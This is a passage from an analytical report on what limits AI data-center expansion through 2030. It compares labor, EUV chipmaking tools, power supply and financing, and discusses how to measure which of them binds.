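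Pay has risen less nationally. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* found that base pay rose in a year by 8.3 percent for welders, 5.6 percent for plumbers and 17.6 percent for construction planners. This fits ThinkSet's finding that people who organize the work are scarcer than most of those who do it. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Drive Skilled Trades Hiring Boom*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reports that many workers earn 25 to 30 percent more at data centers than in their previous jobs, and that some contractors turn down projects because they can't staff them.

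This is good evidence that labor is expensive and hard to find, but weaker evidence that labor limits how many gigawatts of data-center capacity open. Voltgrid News notes that CNBC did not name any project delayed by a specific number of months because of labor. Thousands of workers have come to Abilene since 2025, and the clearest delays there so far have been in home construction.

### Will higher pay solve the problem?

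Developers can afford to pay workers much more. If a worker costs $150,000 a year, the 5,000 worker-years needed to build a gigawatt of facility power cost $750 million, or a little over $900 million per gigawatt of servers. Doubling their pay would add 2 to 3 percent to the $38 billion total. An AI cloud that earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt could recover the added cost by opening about a month earlier. Homebuilders and cities can't match such offers, so a shortage of electricians is likely to delay their projects first.

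Higher pay mostly moves electricians from one job to another, and training a new one takes about four years of apprenticeship. To get more electricians sooner, Texas has made it easier for those from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses, but this also only moves existing workers. If half of the workers at the Abilene campus are electricians, that campus alone needs as many as 3.5 percent of the roughly 71,000 electricians in Texas.

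Companies are also paying for training. Meta and ABC have started a $115 million academy, and Fortune (2026) reports that BlackRock is spending $100 million and Lowe's $250 million to train tradespeople. Apprentices become useful well before they qualify. Wristen hires teenagers straight from high school and says they make costly mistakes for about four or five months. Training could therefore supply more helpers by 2027, but licensed electricians must supervise them, and few people who started in 2026 will qualify before 2030.

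### Building more of the site in factories

Developers can reduce the work on site by ordering prefabricated modules, such as an electrical room with its switchgear and wiring installed. Factory workers assemble and test the module, and a smaller crew connects it at the site. The factory can be in a city with more workers, and each person can learn one repeated task instead of a whole trade. Chinese builders have used this approach for years. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the hyperscalers that pay high wages and provide housing in Abilene are increasingly turning to prefabrication for their next sites.

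If modules cut on-site work by 30 percent, opening 50 GW a year at average staffing would take 175,000 workers instead of 250,000. The 30 percent is an illustration; SemiAnalysis gives no measured saving in its public report.

The New Jersey campus is a useful test because DataOne relied heavily on prefabrication there. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is fast for the industry but more than twice as long as planned. Prefabrication sped up construction, but late equipment and the installation of electrical and cooling systems still caused delays. This was DataOne's first American data center, so an experienced builder might do better.

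Modules relieve the labor shortage more than the equipment shortage. A factory-built electrical room contains the same switchgear as one that electricians assemble on site, and the campus still needs its large transformers. Modules also do little to reduce the need for specialists who connect and test everything at the end. That work is especially demanding at off-grid sites. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told Latitude Media that there aren't enough people who can do the sophisticated electrical work that a data center's own grid requires.

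## 2027 to 2030: the ceilings that analysts project

The many factories and power plants that companies ordered in 2025 and 2026 will relieve some of the current shortages as they open, but Patel expects chips to stay scarce. He argues that ASML will be the limit by 2028 or 2029. This Dutch company makes all the world's EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest layers of advanced chips and cost $300 million to $400 million each. Patel calculates from ASML's output that the world could make chips for at most 200 GW of servers in 2030.

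### From EUV tools to gigawatts

To print a layer, a chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and a lithography tool projects a pattern onto it. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through this about 70 times, including about 20 passes through an EUV tool. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin servers takes about 55,000 of these wafers:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes

It also takes about 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Patel estimates about 2 million passes for all the wafers combined, which leaves an average of about five for each 5-nanometer or memory wafer.

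He assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

A gigawatt therefore needs about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. In March 2026 he estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 tools and that ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. That gives around 700 tools by the end of the decade:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

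The figure of 700 includes tools that ASML will ship during 2030. ASML takes each tool apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there over many months, so those tools would add little to that year's chip output. Without them, the ceiling is about 170 GW.

Patel doubts that ASML could double its output quickly. Each tool has about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses, mostly from the German company Zeiss, and he guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, many of which expect less demand from AI than their customers do.

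### Fewer tools for AI, or faster ones

Patel acknowledges that phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV tools. Enverus, an energy research firm, estimates that AI took 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will take about 30 percent by 2030. The 2030 figure may be too low, since SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's N3 wafers as early as 2027.

Patel also ignores improvements in tool speed, to keep the calculation simple. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML rates its current standard tool at 220 wafers an hour or more. It plans a model rated at 260 for 2027 or 2028 and one rated at 300 for 2030 or 2031. If the whole fleet sped up by about a third, roughly the gain from 220 to 300, Patel's 75 wafers an hour would become 100. That is optimistic for 2030, although ASML also sells upgrades for tools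 already in use.

| Share of 700 tools used for AI | At 75 wafers an hour | At 100 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 207 GW | 276 GW |
| Half | 103 GW | 138 GW |
| 30 percent | 62 GW | 83 GW |

(The first figure is 207 instead of 200 because the table uses 3.4 tools per gigawatt.)

Patel doesn't explain why 75 is so far below the rated speeds. Older tools account for only part of the gap, since even the 2023 model is rated at 160. But his figure gives about the right answer for 2025. OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* reports that ASML shipped 48 tools that year, so chipmakers had roughly 250 on average. If AI used 20 to 25 percent of them, Patel's method gives 14 to 18 GW of servers. Epoch AI's sales data imply about 15 GW, after subtracting cooling and losses. Doubling the speed would give around 30 GW, which is far too much.

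Enverus forecasts only 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Its figure for 2023, 1.2 GW, is close to the 1.1 GW in Epoch AI's table for chips without their servers, so the forecast may count only the power of the chips. Doubling it to include the rest of the server gives about 50 GW, not far from the table's 62 GW.

### ASML's new plans

ASML is now expanding faster than Patel assumed. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV tools, planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass 100 about two years earlier than Patel projected. These plans already allow for Terafab, the chip factory Musk wants to build in Texas, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*.

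Some of the increase will come from building each tool faster. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time a tool spends in its clean rooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. The same space could then produce about 40 percent more tools. That would cover the increase for 2027, but not the 69 percent that the two increases compound to. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

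Even this expansion would raise the 2030 ceiling only modestly, because many of the tools already exist. If ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 on, chipmakers would have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 216 GW. If it kept increasing output by 30 percent a year, they would have about 865, enough for 247 GW.

In April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors several times that the company would not be the bottleneck for AI, according to a post on the forum SemiWiki. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October he expected demand for the company's tools to exceed planned supply in both years, and that some customers were asking to order for 2029 and 2030. This supports Patel's prediction, though chipmakers may also order early because they fear a shortage.

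### Tools need factories

Chipmakers also need factories to house the tools. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW would take 11 million N3 wafers a year, about ten times the minimum N3 output implied by SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026. TSMC's four additional N3 factories open in 2027 and 2028. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so it must be under construction by about 2027 to contribute much in 2030.

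Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested 150,000 N3 wafers a month and eventually a similar number of 2-nanometer wafers. Together that is 3.6 million wafers a year, enough for about 65 GW if all of them went to AI. His rough guess is probably low, since chipmakers wouldn't order hundreds of EUV tools without planning factories to put them in. For 2030, 60 to 100 GW looks more realistic than 200 GW.

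If EUV tools ran short, chipmakers could make AI chips on older 7-nanometer lines, which can operate without them. Dwarkesh Patel thought this might add 50 to 100 GW. Dylan Patel considers it possible but unlikely, because the work would have to be split across more chips, and moving data between chips takes time and power.

Companies could also run each chip at higher power. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter. Doubling that would raise the chip ceiling to 400 GW, because chips from the same wafers would draw twice as much power, but Patel thinks it might make them only 20 percent faster.

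### Forecasts of a power shortage

McKinsey's *Powering AI* compares the generating capacity the United States will have with what data centers will need. The country has about 40 GW to spare and about 100 GW of committed new plants, but expects to lose 50 to 75 GW to retirements by 2030:

40 + 100 − (50 to 75) = 65 to 90 GW

Data centers will need about 120 GW more power to support 84 GW of new servers, so the country will be 30 to 55 GW short. McKinsey expects on-site plants to fill part of the gap but suggests power may be scarcer than computing.

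Morgan Stanley's projections extend only to 2028. In February, its *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) projected that US data-center demand could reach 74 GW by then, with power access for only about 25 GW. By August the bank was projecting a need for 68 GW between 2026 and 2028. The Motley Fool (2026) reports that projects under construction cover about 15 GW of that need and available or contracted grid capacity covers another 15 GW. That leaves a gap of 38 GW before counting faster sources such as on-site gas plants and fuel cells, sites beside nuclear plants and converted Bitcoin mines.

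Morgan Stanley estimates power demand from expected chip sales. In December 2025 it raised its estimate of the power shortfall from 44 to 47 GW because it expected Nvidia to sell more chips, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). Its forecast is more relevant than one based on utilities' connection requests, because it compares the power supply with the chips that will need it. But if TSMC can't make all those chips, the shortfall will be smaller.

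The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that power shortages would restrict 40 percent of existing AI data centers by 2027. In June, Gartner (2026) wrote that power availability was now constraining AI capacity and that the grid would not be able to supply future construction. It expects the power demand of all the world's data centers to grow from 132 GW in 2026 to 290 GW in 2030, or about 40 GW a year.

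Gartner doesn't estimate how much power will be available, so its forecast contains no ceiling. Gartner (2025) expected data centers to use 980 terawatt-hours in 2030, and seven months later it raised that forecast to more than 1,200. Data centers can use that much only if the power is available, so the forecasts are hard to reconcile with Gartner's warning.

### The ceilings side by side

The table converts each projection to gigawatts of servers per year. It leaves out forecasts of the total in place by 2030, such as the one in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). The McKinsey and Morgan Stanley rows exclude most on-site power and cover all data centers, so AI would get only part of each figure. The turbine row assumes that every turbine goes to AI and that sites need as many spares as OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas.

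| Input | Projection | Region and unit | Servers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools, all used for AI (Patel) | 200 GW in 2030 | World, servers | 200 GW |
| EUV tools, half used for AI | 100 GW in 2030 | World, servers | 100 GW |
| AI chips (Enverus) | 18 to 35 GW in 2030 | World, probably chips alone | 36 to 70 GW |
| US power supply (McKinsey) | 65 to 90 GW over 2026–2030 | US, generating capacity | 9 to 13 GW |
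| US power supply (Morgan Stanley) | 30 GW over 2026–2028 | US, facility power | 8 GW |
| Gas turbines (Patel's interview) | 60 GW a year | World, nameplate capacity | 37 GW |
| Labor (Abilene staffing) | 50 GW a year, using 16 percent of US electricians | US, facility power | 40 GW |

Transformers are left out because Wood Mackenzie and the Johns Hopkins researchers measured the transformer shortage as a percentage of demand, which can't be converted to gigawatts of data centers. The labor figure is a pace that the industry could probably staff after several years of hiring, rather than a hard limit.

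The figures for American power supply are by far the lowest. They are close to the growth in 2025, when the grid power supplied to US data centers rose by 25 percent, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That increase was about 13 GW, enough for roughly 10 GW of servers. If the United States keeps 70 percent of AI data centers and the world makes chips for 60 to 100 GW of servers in 2030, the country will need power for 42 to 70 GW of servers that year.

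Patel expects about half of new capacity to have on-site power by the end of the decade. The grid would then have to supply the other 21 to 35 GW, at least one and a half times McKinsey's figure. The on-site half would need 35 to 58 GW of generators a year, which is close to the world's output of large turbines, though some of the generators would be engines and fuel cells. On these numbers, power would limit growth in the United States before chips did, unless data centers found another large source of power.

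Patel hopes to free 200 GW by using the grid's idle hours, which would come to 40 GW a year over five years. His claim that power won't be the limit in 2030 therefore depends heavily on regulators and utilities allowing this.

Labor would also become a serious problem near Patel's ceiling. If 70 percent of 200 GW went to the United States, construction at Abilene's staffing levels would require more than half of the country's electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" but expects wages to double or triple, electricians to come from abroad and builders to prefabricate much more, with factories in Asia shipping whole rows of servers ready to connect.

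### Why Patel and Morgan Stanley disagree

Morgan Stanley and Patel largely agree on how many chips will need power in the near term. Morgan Stanley's 68 GW over three years is about 23 GW a year, and Patel's forecast for 2026 comes to 24 to 26 GW including cooling and losses. They differ mainly in how much power they expect from outside the normal grid process.

Morgan Stanley seems to have become less optimistic about how much power the faster sources can supply. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* gives an earlier estimate of a 44 GW shortfall without those sources and roughly 13 GW with them, which implies that they could supply about 31 GW. By October the bank expected a shortfall of around a third. If that means a third of the 68 GW, or 23 GW, the faster sources would fill only about 15 GW of the 38 GW gap.

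SemiAnalysis, by contrast, has counted binding orders for enough on-site generators to run 40 to 46 GW of servers, which would more than close the gap. Some of those generators will arrive after 2028, and others may lack gas or permits. Counting how many are running by the end of 2028 could settle the disagreement.

Patel also assumes that developers can solve most problems by paying more, since power is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Morgan Stanley now doubts this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports the bank's view that opposition grows faster than a project's size, and that some states are setting thresholds, such as New York's 50 MW, above which data centers face stricter treatment. Both are a particular problem for gigawatt campuses. Patel replies that the country has 50 states and that someone in Texas or Wyoming will say yes. That argument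 is weaker now that the governor-elect of Texas wants a moratorium.

Analysts at Enverus, an energy research firm, do not expect power to be the limiting factor. They argue that enough capital can expand power, land and cooling, while the supply of advanced wafers depends on how many EUV tools ASML ships. In the near term, though, they see packaging as the main bottleneck.

### A gigawatt a week

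OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel considers this compatible with his 200 GW ceiling because it is about a quarter of that total, and he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. But if the world makes chips for only 60 to 100 GW a year, OpenAI would need 52 to 87 percent of them. A quarter would be enough for 15 to 25 GW.

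Musk has talked of putting 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google probably need about as much as OpenAI. Together these ambitions come to about 256 GW a year, more than all the EUV tools in the world could support. Servers in orbit would avoid the power shortage on the ground but would need the same chips.

### What the money allows

Companies must also pay for this growth. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, while Epoch AI puts it at $38 billion. At Patel's figure, Altman's goal would cost $2.6 trillion a year and 200 GW would cost $10 trillion. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, expects six large cloud companies to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to Lichtenberg. At Patel's figure, the 2027 total would buy about 20 GW. In January, World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon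 to fund AI?* argued that finance was becoming the binding constraint, ahead of chips and power.

Until recently, the largest companies could fund their capital spending from their own earnings. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23 percent. If those trends continued, the group's spending would exceed its operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Epoch AI notes that these dates are extrapolations and that AI could make cash flow grow faster.

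A rough projection shows how much would then depend on outside investors. If cash flow and spending are both about $785 billion in 2026, the trends lead to very different amounts by 2030:

| Growth from 2026 | Amount in 2030 | Capacity at $50 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 23 percent a year, like cash flow | $1.8 trillion | 36 GW |
| 70 percent a year, like spending | $6.6 trillion | 131 GW |

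The companies' own cash would pay for at most 36 GW a year, less than Altman wants for OpenAI alone. To reach 131 GW, investors would have to provide nearly $5 trillion in a single year. Moody's forecast implies spending will grow only about 27 percent in 2027, which is much closer to the first row. In May, Epoch AI also judged that faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes, with yearly spending already near $1 trillion.

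Outside money usually costs a company more than its own cash, and the cost rises as the company borrows more, as Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* illustrates. So far, investors have been willing to provide outside money. Alphabet, for example, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that AI companies can borrow. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five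 data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers.

Much of this money was available because larger companies shared the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support to the data centers. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028.

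Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The case supports that conclusion for 2026 and perhaps 2027, but it is weaker evidence about 2030. At $35 billion per gigawatt, chips for 20 GW would take $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited debt. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt both companies at the same time as Anthropic. Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years* raises a related worry, that suppliers are financing their own sales.

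Investors became more nervous after Epoch AI's study. On November 5, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and lenders may also become more cautious. But lower share prices don't cancel signed contracts. ASML and TSMC made their optimistic statements in mid-October, before the worst of the fall, so those statements don't account for any changes customers have since made to their plans.

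### If investors pull back

Money fits into the minimum rule as one more term:

capacity added = min(chips, power, equipment, labor, money ÷ cost per gigawatt)

In the hypothetical year described at the start, equipment limited construction to 22 GW. If investors provide only $750 billion and each gigawatt costs $50 billion, the industry builds 15 GW. It then has enough equipment for another 7 GW, and enough chips, power and labor for even more. Money is the limit in this case, so a new chip factory or power line would not add capacity.

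Scarcity can also tighten this limit by raising prices. If shortages of memory and electricians pushed the cost to $60 billion per gigawatt, the same $750 billion would buy only 12.5 GW.

A loss of funding would affect supply in stages, because companies order turbines and chip factories years ahead. If funding dried up in 2027, the factories and generators due in 2028 would still come online, and supply would exceed demand for a while. Suppliers would then stop expanding, as turbine makers did after orders collapsed in the early 2000s. If investors returned in 2029, chips and turbines would be scarce again, and new factories would take until 2031 or later to open.

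## Measurements that could show which input binds

Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but the competing explanations also imply different conditions at data centers today. If chips are the limit, there should be finished buildings without servers, whereas a limit on power, equipment or labor should leave servers uninstalled until buildings are ready.

| Sign | If chips bind | If power, equipment or labor binds |
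|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Only as many as normal delivery times explain | A growing share of all chips sold |
| Time from shipment to first use | Short and steady | Getting longer |
| Finished buildings with power | Some stand empty | They fill at once and cost more to rent |
| Old chips | Keep their price | Lose value, as owners replace them to free up power |
| Late sites | Ready, but without servers | Waiting for the grid, a transformer or a crew |

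If unused chips and empty powered buildings both accumulate, the most likely causes are weak demand, a lack of money, or chips being in the wrong region. The rise in H100 rental prices by March 2026 supported the view that chips were the limit, but the other signs are harder to interpret.

### Chips in storage

It is hard to tell from company accounts how many chips are idle. A cloud company buys chips for its own use, so it records them as property and equipment, and it usually groups those not yet running with unfinished buildings. A quarterly count of chips received but not yet running would settle much of the dispute, but the half-dozen largest buyers don't publish one.

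The best public evidence concerns Microsoft. In August 2026, ServerNews reported on a Guardian investigation based on internal documents, which found that the company was running 2.2 million AI chips, half as many as experts had forecast. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), Zitron, who worked on the investigation, says he believes that most of Microsoft's GPUs are in storage and that cloud companies generally take years to install them. But the Guardian article raised the possibility that Microsoft was short of chips. The count fits both explanations, because it doesn't show how many chips Microsoft had bought. Zitron also couldn't confirm that the count included chips reserved for OpenAI.

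Zitron calculates that the 2.2 million chips need 2 GW, and cites a Bloomberg report that about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW is for AI chips. His figure is about 900 watts per chip. Even an H100 needs about 1,400 watts including its share of the server, so he probably counted only the chips. The full servers would need about 3.5 GW.

### How long chips wait

Some chips are always waiting, even when there is plenty of power:

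chips waiting = chips sold per quarter × quarters from sale to first use

Some chips are always waiting to be installed, so a stock of unused chips suggests a power shortage only if it grows faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists third-quarter 2025 sales of chips rated at 2.1 GW, enough for about 3.7 GW of servers. If chips normally go into use one quarter after sale, enough for 3.7 GW of servers were waiting at the end of September, or 6.7 GW if they take two quarters. Sales measured in computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a stock that only doubled in a year would not be a sign of a power shortage.

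Nobody publishes a measured average for the wait. Epoch AI assumes one quarter when it works out which chips a site probably contains, and four months for Huawei's site in Horinger. If the real wait grew to a year, Epoch AI's method would not detect the change and would list newer chips at some sites than those sites have.

### Satellite tracking

With satellite images, analysts can check sites without relying on their owners. Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside a building, estimates from their type and size how much heat they can remove, and converts this to IT power. At Google's data center in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when it misidentifies the equipment. It once calculated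 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Its earlier count of 96 sites had 0.6 GW less IT power. Half of the increase came from Colossus 2, which grew from 946 to 1,246 MW. But the total also rises when Epoch AI finds a site that was already running, so its growth overstates how fast the industry is adding capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in 2025, while the newer database covers an estimated 46 percent.

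Cooling units show how many servers a building has room for, but not how many are inside. Analysts also look for signs of activity, such as moving fans, water vapor and parked cars. These can show that a building is running, but a half-full building might look much like a full one.

### Chips sold and gigawatts running

If 15.7 GW is 46 percent of the total, the world has 34 GW of AI servers. This figure can't be used to check chip sales, because Epoch AI calculated the 46 percent by comparing its sites with chip sales. The same is true of the 33 GW implied by its earlier count.

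The sites alone provide a test of how long chips wait to be installed. Epoch AI's ratio for most servers is 1.74 watts of IT power per watt of chip, so 15.7 GW of servers would contain about 9 GW of chips. According to Epoch AI's sales table, manufacturers' total sales reached that level in July 2025. If companies install chips in the order they buy them, everything sold before July 2025 was running by late November 2026, and the typical wait was no longer than about 16 months. This counts against Zitron's claim that installation takes years. This estimate assumes that the cooled buildings are full, and it still allows for a wait of a year, which would be a serious backlog.

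We can also compare chip sales with new capacity over the same year. Assuming a one-quarter delay after sale, chips sold from October 2024 through September 2025 would have started running during 2025. Their combined rating is 6.8 GW. By Epoch AI's ratios, a whole site needs 2 to 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, so these chips needed 14 to 17 GW. The U.S. share, 70 percent, was 10 to 12 GW.

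S&P Global's count of grid power for American data centers rose by about 13 GW in 2025. That was enough for the year's AI chips if nearly all of it went to AI, but if only half did, there was no new site for chips needing 3 to 5 GW. BloombergNEF expects AI to use slightly more than half of American data-center capacity, but AI's share of new capacity is probably higher. Companies can also replace ordinary servers with AI chips or generate power on site, and neither adds to the 13 GW. So there may have been a large backlog of chips in 2025, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

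### Why the counts disagree

Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 GW in 2026, whereas Sightline counted nearly 6 GW for the whole world in 2025. Chip sales can explain most of the gap:

| Count | Region and year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites that opened (Sightline) | World, 2025 | Nearly 6 GW |
| Servers for the chips sold in the year to September 2025 | World, 2025 | 12 GW |
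| The American 70 percent of those servers | US, 2025 | 8 GW |
| The same, after another year of 2.2-fold growth | US, 2026 | 18 GW |
| Forecast of servers added (Patel) | US, 2026 | 20 GW |

The first step, from 6 to 12 GW, comes from a difference in scope. Sightline leaves out smaller sites, older projects and new chips in old buildings. It also counts only finished sites, while the 12 GW figure is calculated as if companies installed every chip within a quarter, so part of this gap could be chips in storage. The largest step comes from the change of year. The rated power of chips sold more than doubled in the year to September 2025, and Patel's forecast, which is plausible, roughly assumes that it will do so again.

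News reports describe the scope of Sightline's study inconsistently. Axios reported the 5 GW under construction for 2026 as a world figure. TechSpot reported the same 5 GW, out of at least 16 GW, as projects in the United States. Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's reply, gives 5 GW out of 12 GW in the United States. The share under construction is 31 percent in the first two versions and 42 percent in the third. ServerNews reports a separate count by the bank Jefferies, which found work under way on only half of the U.S. capacity due in 2026.

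Power estimates also differ in which equipment they include. Epoch AI used one set of sales data to estimate over 10 GW for the chips alone and about 30 GW with servers, cooling and power losses.

### Empty buildings and the price of space

The 1.6 percent vacancy rate for the main North American markets is more than a year old, dating from mid-2025. Vacancy is also a poor test of a chip shortage, because a building with a signed lease counts as occupied even if its tenant has no servers to put in it.

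Leases are a more recent measure of demand. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reported in October that companies had signed slightly under $1 trillion of binding data-center leases so far that year, though its subtitle gives $1.3 trillion. Companies would be unlikely to commit so much if they expected powered space to be plentiful. But these leases are mostly for future sites, so they are weak evidence of which input was short in October. A better measure would be the premium tenants pay for power available now over power available in two years. If chips bind, that premium should shrink.

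In the same report, SemiAnalysis makes a prediction that such data could test. It expects the world to add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. The firm has identified 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due that year, most of them over half finished, so Gerstner's figure looks too low unless many of them stall. SemiAnalysis thinks memory and processors could then become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, whereas Patel said in March that the shortage had already moved back to chips.

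If the 50 GW is critical IT capacity and all of it is for AI, filling it would take about four times as many chips as companies installed in 2025. Chip supply would have to grow that much in two years, nearly matching its recent growth rate. Even a modest slowdown would leave powered buildings empty, although ordinary servers will take some of the space. If these buildings open and fill immediately, the case for a chip shortage in 2027 will be much weaker.

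### Tracing a delay to its cause

The reason for a site's delay can distinguish a shortage of power from a shortage of equipment or labor, which the other signs don't do. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) relays a report that Microsoft withdrew from a planned site in Essex after learning that it might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s. Power was the limit at that site. It isn't necessarily the limit worldwide, because Microsoft can send its chips elsewhere.

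Satellite images rarely reveal why construction has stalled. Epoch AI could see that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus had paused in January 2025, but an idle site looks the same whether the owner is short of transformers, short of workers or no longer wants to build. Permits and company statements can explain the pause, though a developer may prefer to blame the utility rather than its own planning.

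If late sites limit growth, chip purchases should eventually fall too. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of American data centers. It also blamed tighter financing and slower revenue growth at AI companies. This is a secondhand account of a forecast, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that SemiAnalysis expects site delays and tighter financing to limit chip sales.

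### What a chip shortage looks like in China

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a useful contrast because US export controls keep Huawei from buying the best chips and memory, while China has abundant energy. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from cooling equipment that four buildings there have room for 286 MW of AI servers. Three were running by August 2026, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has about three quarters of an H100's computing power.

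Colossus 2 now has 18 times as much computing power as Horinger, using Epoch AI's November figure for the American site. It has about 7 times as much IT power, and its chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing power per watt. Huawei therefore has too few chips, and the chips it has are less efficient. Cheap electricity can only compensate for the lower efficiency.

Some of the expected signs of a chip shortage appear at Horinger. One building was almost complete in February 2025 but was not running until May 2026, according to Epoch AI's timeline. Reported rack occupancy in the surrounding district is only about 76 percent. Neither sign is conclusive, since the late building still lacked several cooling towers and racks can also be empty because customers are scarce.

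Production figures are stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. Running all of them would take about 2 GW, less than a sixth of the grid power that American data centers added in 2025.

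This shows that plentiful power doesn't produce much computing without chips. It doesn't show that chips limit American companies, which can buy from TSMC and the Korean memory makers. It also doesn't show how China's grid would cope with American demand, as Huawei has enough power partly because it has so few chips to run.

### Surveys and sellers

Futurum Group's *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) reports a survey of organizations' decision-makers in which 26 percent named accelerators as their biggest constraint and 23 percent named power and cooling. Another 15 percent named budgets, and shortages of skilled staff and waits for networking equipment were each named by 11 percent. The press release gives no sample size. The survey would need about 2,100 respondents for the three-point lead of accelerators over power and cooling to be statistically significant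 at the usual 95 percent level.

The survey is decent evidence that ordinary companies struggle to get both chips and power, but it can't show which one limits total data-center growth, which would be hard to learn even from a large survey. The survey presumably counts each organization once, while a few cloud companies buy most AI chips. A firm that rents its computing may also blame a GPU shortage when its cloud provider has GPUs but no power for them. The research also dates from 2025. And although the release's headline names chips, Futurum's research director, Brendan Burke, calls power generation "a binding ceiling on hyperscaler expansion" in the same release.

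Companies that sell a scarce input, or a way around it, have a reason to exaggerate the shortage. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing buildings because new AI data centers take too long to build. The delays are real, but SambaNova would benefit from the claim even if they weren't. TSMC would similarly benefit from claims of a chip shortage, and turbine makers from claims of a power shortage.

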